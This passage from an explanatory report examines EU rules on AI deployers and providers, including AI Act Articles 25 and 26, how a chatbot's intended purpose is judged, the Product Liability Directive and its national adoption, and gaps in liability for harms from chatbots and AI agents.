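Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

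These duties address what went wrong in Detroit better than another warning would. Donald Bussa had received no training as a detective, according to Williams's complaint, and the department's rules on face recognition did not apply to him. Under Article 26, his department would have had to correct both problems.

The rules written specifically for police face searches are weaker in one respect. Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of such a system, but unlike Detroit's settlement, the rules do not require the additional evidence to be independent of the match. Like Detroit's 2019 policy, they therefore leave room for an arrest based on a match and a line-up. Police also need a judge or another independent authority to approve a targeted search within 48 hours, but not when they are first identifying a potential suspect from facts linked to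 the crime, as they were in the search that produced Williams's name.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new one by supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this duty and made breaching it punishable by a fine.

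The original company can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair to the company, but a deployer that ignores this restriction may then have to assess a model it did not build, without the documents that explain how it works.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called this rule a potential "massive time bomb". A rejected applicant could discover the screening by requesting their personal data, and the employer could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

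It is unclear whether one employee's shortcut would be enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

### A chatbot that recruiters use against its terms

The provider of a general chatbot can try to avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Some providers began doing this before the Commission gave any guidance. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, told the news service MLex, in an article published by CEE Legal Matters, that such a company could distinguish between designing a system for a purpose and merely failing to prevent its use for that purpose.

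The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, weaken that argument. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

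Suppose a company's terms forbid using its chatbot in hiring, but a video on its website shows a recruiter uploading 40 CVs and receiving a ranked shortlist. Ranking applicants is a listed use. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the draft treats software that scores CVs for suitability as high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the draft, the video would outweigh the terms, and the company would have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It would have to assess how the chatbot could treat applicants unfairly and write proper instructions for recruiters.

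The result changes with what the company publishes:

| What the company publishes | Is hiring part of the intended purpose? | Who has the provider's duties if an employer ranks CVs |
|---|---|---|
| The terms forbid hiring, but the marketing shows recruiters | Yes | The chatbot company |
| All materials present the chatbot as suitable for any task, with no exclusions | Yes | The chatbot company |
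| All materials exclude hiring and none promotes it | No | Probably the employer |

An employer who copied the video would be a deployer of a high-risk system, with a duty to follow the instructions and tell applicants about the system, but the terms would forbid the use that the video encouraged. The draft's general principles settle how to classify the chatbot in that case, but not whether the employer has broken its own duty. Penalising the employer for believing the advertisement would be unfair, though a careful employer would ask the company to resolve the contradiction before using the chatbot on real applicants.

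The company could make its position clearer by removing the video and excluding hiring everywhere, or by selling a separate hiring product that meets the high-risk rules. But the general principles concern how a company describes its product and do not require it to enforce the exclusion. A company with consistent documents could know that employers upload thousands of CVs a day, keep them as subscribers, and argue that the employers are responsible. A requirement to act on repeated violations would prevent this.

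The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators will probably start from them when applying the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

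### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Act provides for fines, but an injured person who wants compensation has to look elsewhere. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and expressly includes software and AI. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text had the cut-off a day later, and a correction moved it.)

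A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, and the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to a recital, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

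These rules would weaken several defences described earlier. A carmaker could not rely on its manual alone if inattention was foreseeable and the car's design did too little to prevent it. A manufacturer also cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a clause like OpenAI's, under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk", would not defeat a claim.

A court may reduce the compensation or refuse it entirely if the injured person was also at fault. For example, a court that valued an injury at €100,000 and found the injured person 40% responsible might award €60,000. A third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, although the manufacturer may try to recover a share from the third party.

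In the Key Largo case, George McGee misused the car, but Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were bystanders. The Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, so Tesla owed $42.57 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. Under the Directive's rule, a court that found the car defective would have made Tesla liable for the full $129 million.

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) describes several ways the Directive makes this easier. A court may presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. This presumption suits a car that brakes for no reason better than a chatbot whose wrong answers look as plausible as its right ones. Someone harmed by a chatbot may get more help from another presumption, which applies when technical complexity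 makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

Under another recital, information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A chatbot provider could therefore argue that bad medical advice is only information. The claimant would answer that the defective product is the software that produced the advice. This seems the better view when the complaint is about missing safeguards or a design that encourages dependence. Courts have not yet decided the question.

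Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also help show that a product is defective. The delay to the AI Act therefore affects compensation claims, because claimants will be unable to rely on the Act's high-risk duties for almost all of the Directive's first year.

### How far member states have adopted the Directive

A directive generally takes effect between companies and individuals only once each country has written it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted how many of the 27 member states had done so by about August:

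| Stage | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland |
| First steps only | 7 | Austria, France, Ireland |
| No known progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were then on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number has probably risen. Austria will almost certainly be late. Its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. People injured in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on its older rules until it adopts the new ones.

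The national laws will also differ. The Directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, but the Dutch draft does not expressly mention that condition. Each country decides whether to compensate pain and suffering. Most drafts, but not Finland's, keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A family in Helsinki could therefore win a claim over a new kind of chatbot failure that a family in Berlin would lose.

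### Uses that fall outside these duties

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if their system is high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. If a company consistently tells people not to use its chatbot for a high-risk purpose, Article 9 does not require it to plan for people who do so anyway. Medical questions and conversations about suicide are among the most predictable uses of a general chatbot, and neither makes it high-risk. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but they deal with risks large enough to affect the EU market as a whole.

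Lawmakers have already departed from this approach once. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. This rule mainly addresses malicious use, but lawmakers could write a similar one for chatbots that people in crisis confide in.

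Neither law covers a use that nobody could have predicted. This is easy to defend, because a company cannot design against something it has no reason to expect. But the victim still bears the loss, and some critics would rather the company paid, since it can spread the cost across all its customers. The number of uncovered uses should fall after release, because Article 9 makes providers of high-risk systems study data from the market, and a use that appears in that data is no longer unpredictable.

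Private users have no duties under the Act. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 also exempts such people from deployers' obligations. A household would struggle to appoint an oversight officer or keep logs, and ordinary law still applies to someone like McGee who injures others. But Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, so private users, who have nobody to supervise them, also have no clear right to instructions under the Act.

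AI agents make it harder to tell who has changed a system's purpose. Suppose a plumber asks his errand agent to read apprenticeship applications and invite the best three applicants to an interview. If the agent's provider has clearly excluded use in hiring, that one instruction may have made the plumber the provider of a high-risk system, with duties he could not carry out, and the agent's provider would not have to help him. If the agent then sent the applications to another company's chatbot for ranking, he might not know which system had chosen the three.

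He would also have little protection if the agent lost his money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that under the Directive a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any losses its agent causes. Many of the harms described earlier, such as a wrongful arrest, a refused nursing stay and a fine for invented citations, are also not in themselves the kind of damage the Directive covers.

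In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the Act does not provide compensation for harm, and much of it does not apply yet.

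Providers' stronger objection is that wider duties would hold them responsible for choices they do not control. A company cannot see what an employer does with a downloaded model, and it might respond to broad liability by blocking useful tasks or leaving the European market. The objection is much weaker when the company runs the system itself, keeps the records and can close accounts. The new ban on sexual images reflects this difference. Its recital suggests that providers who keep control through a platform could monitor for misuse, and that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how they released the system, including whether it is open source.
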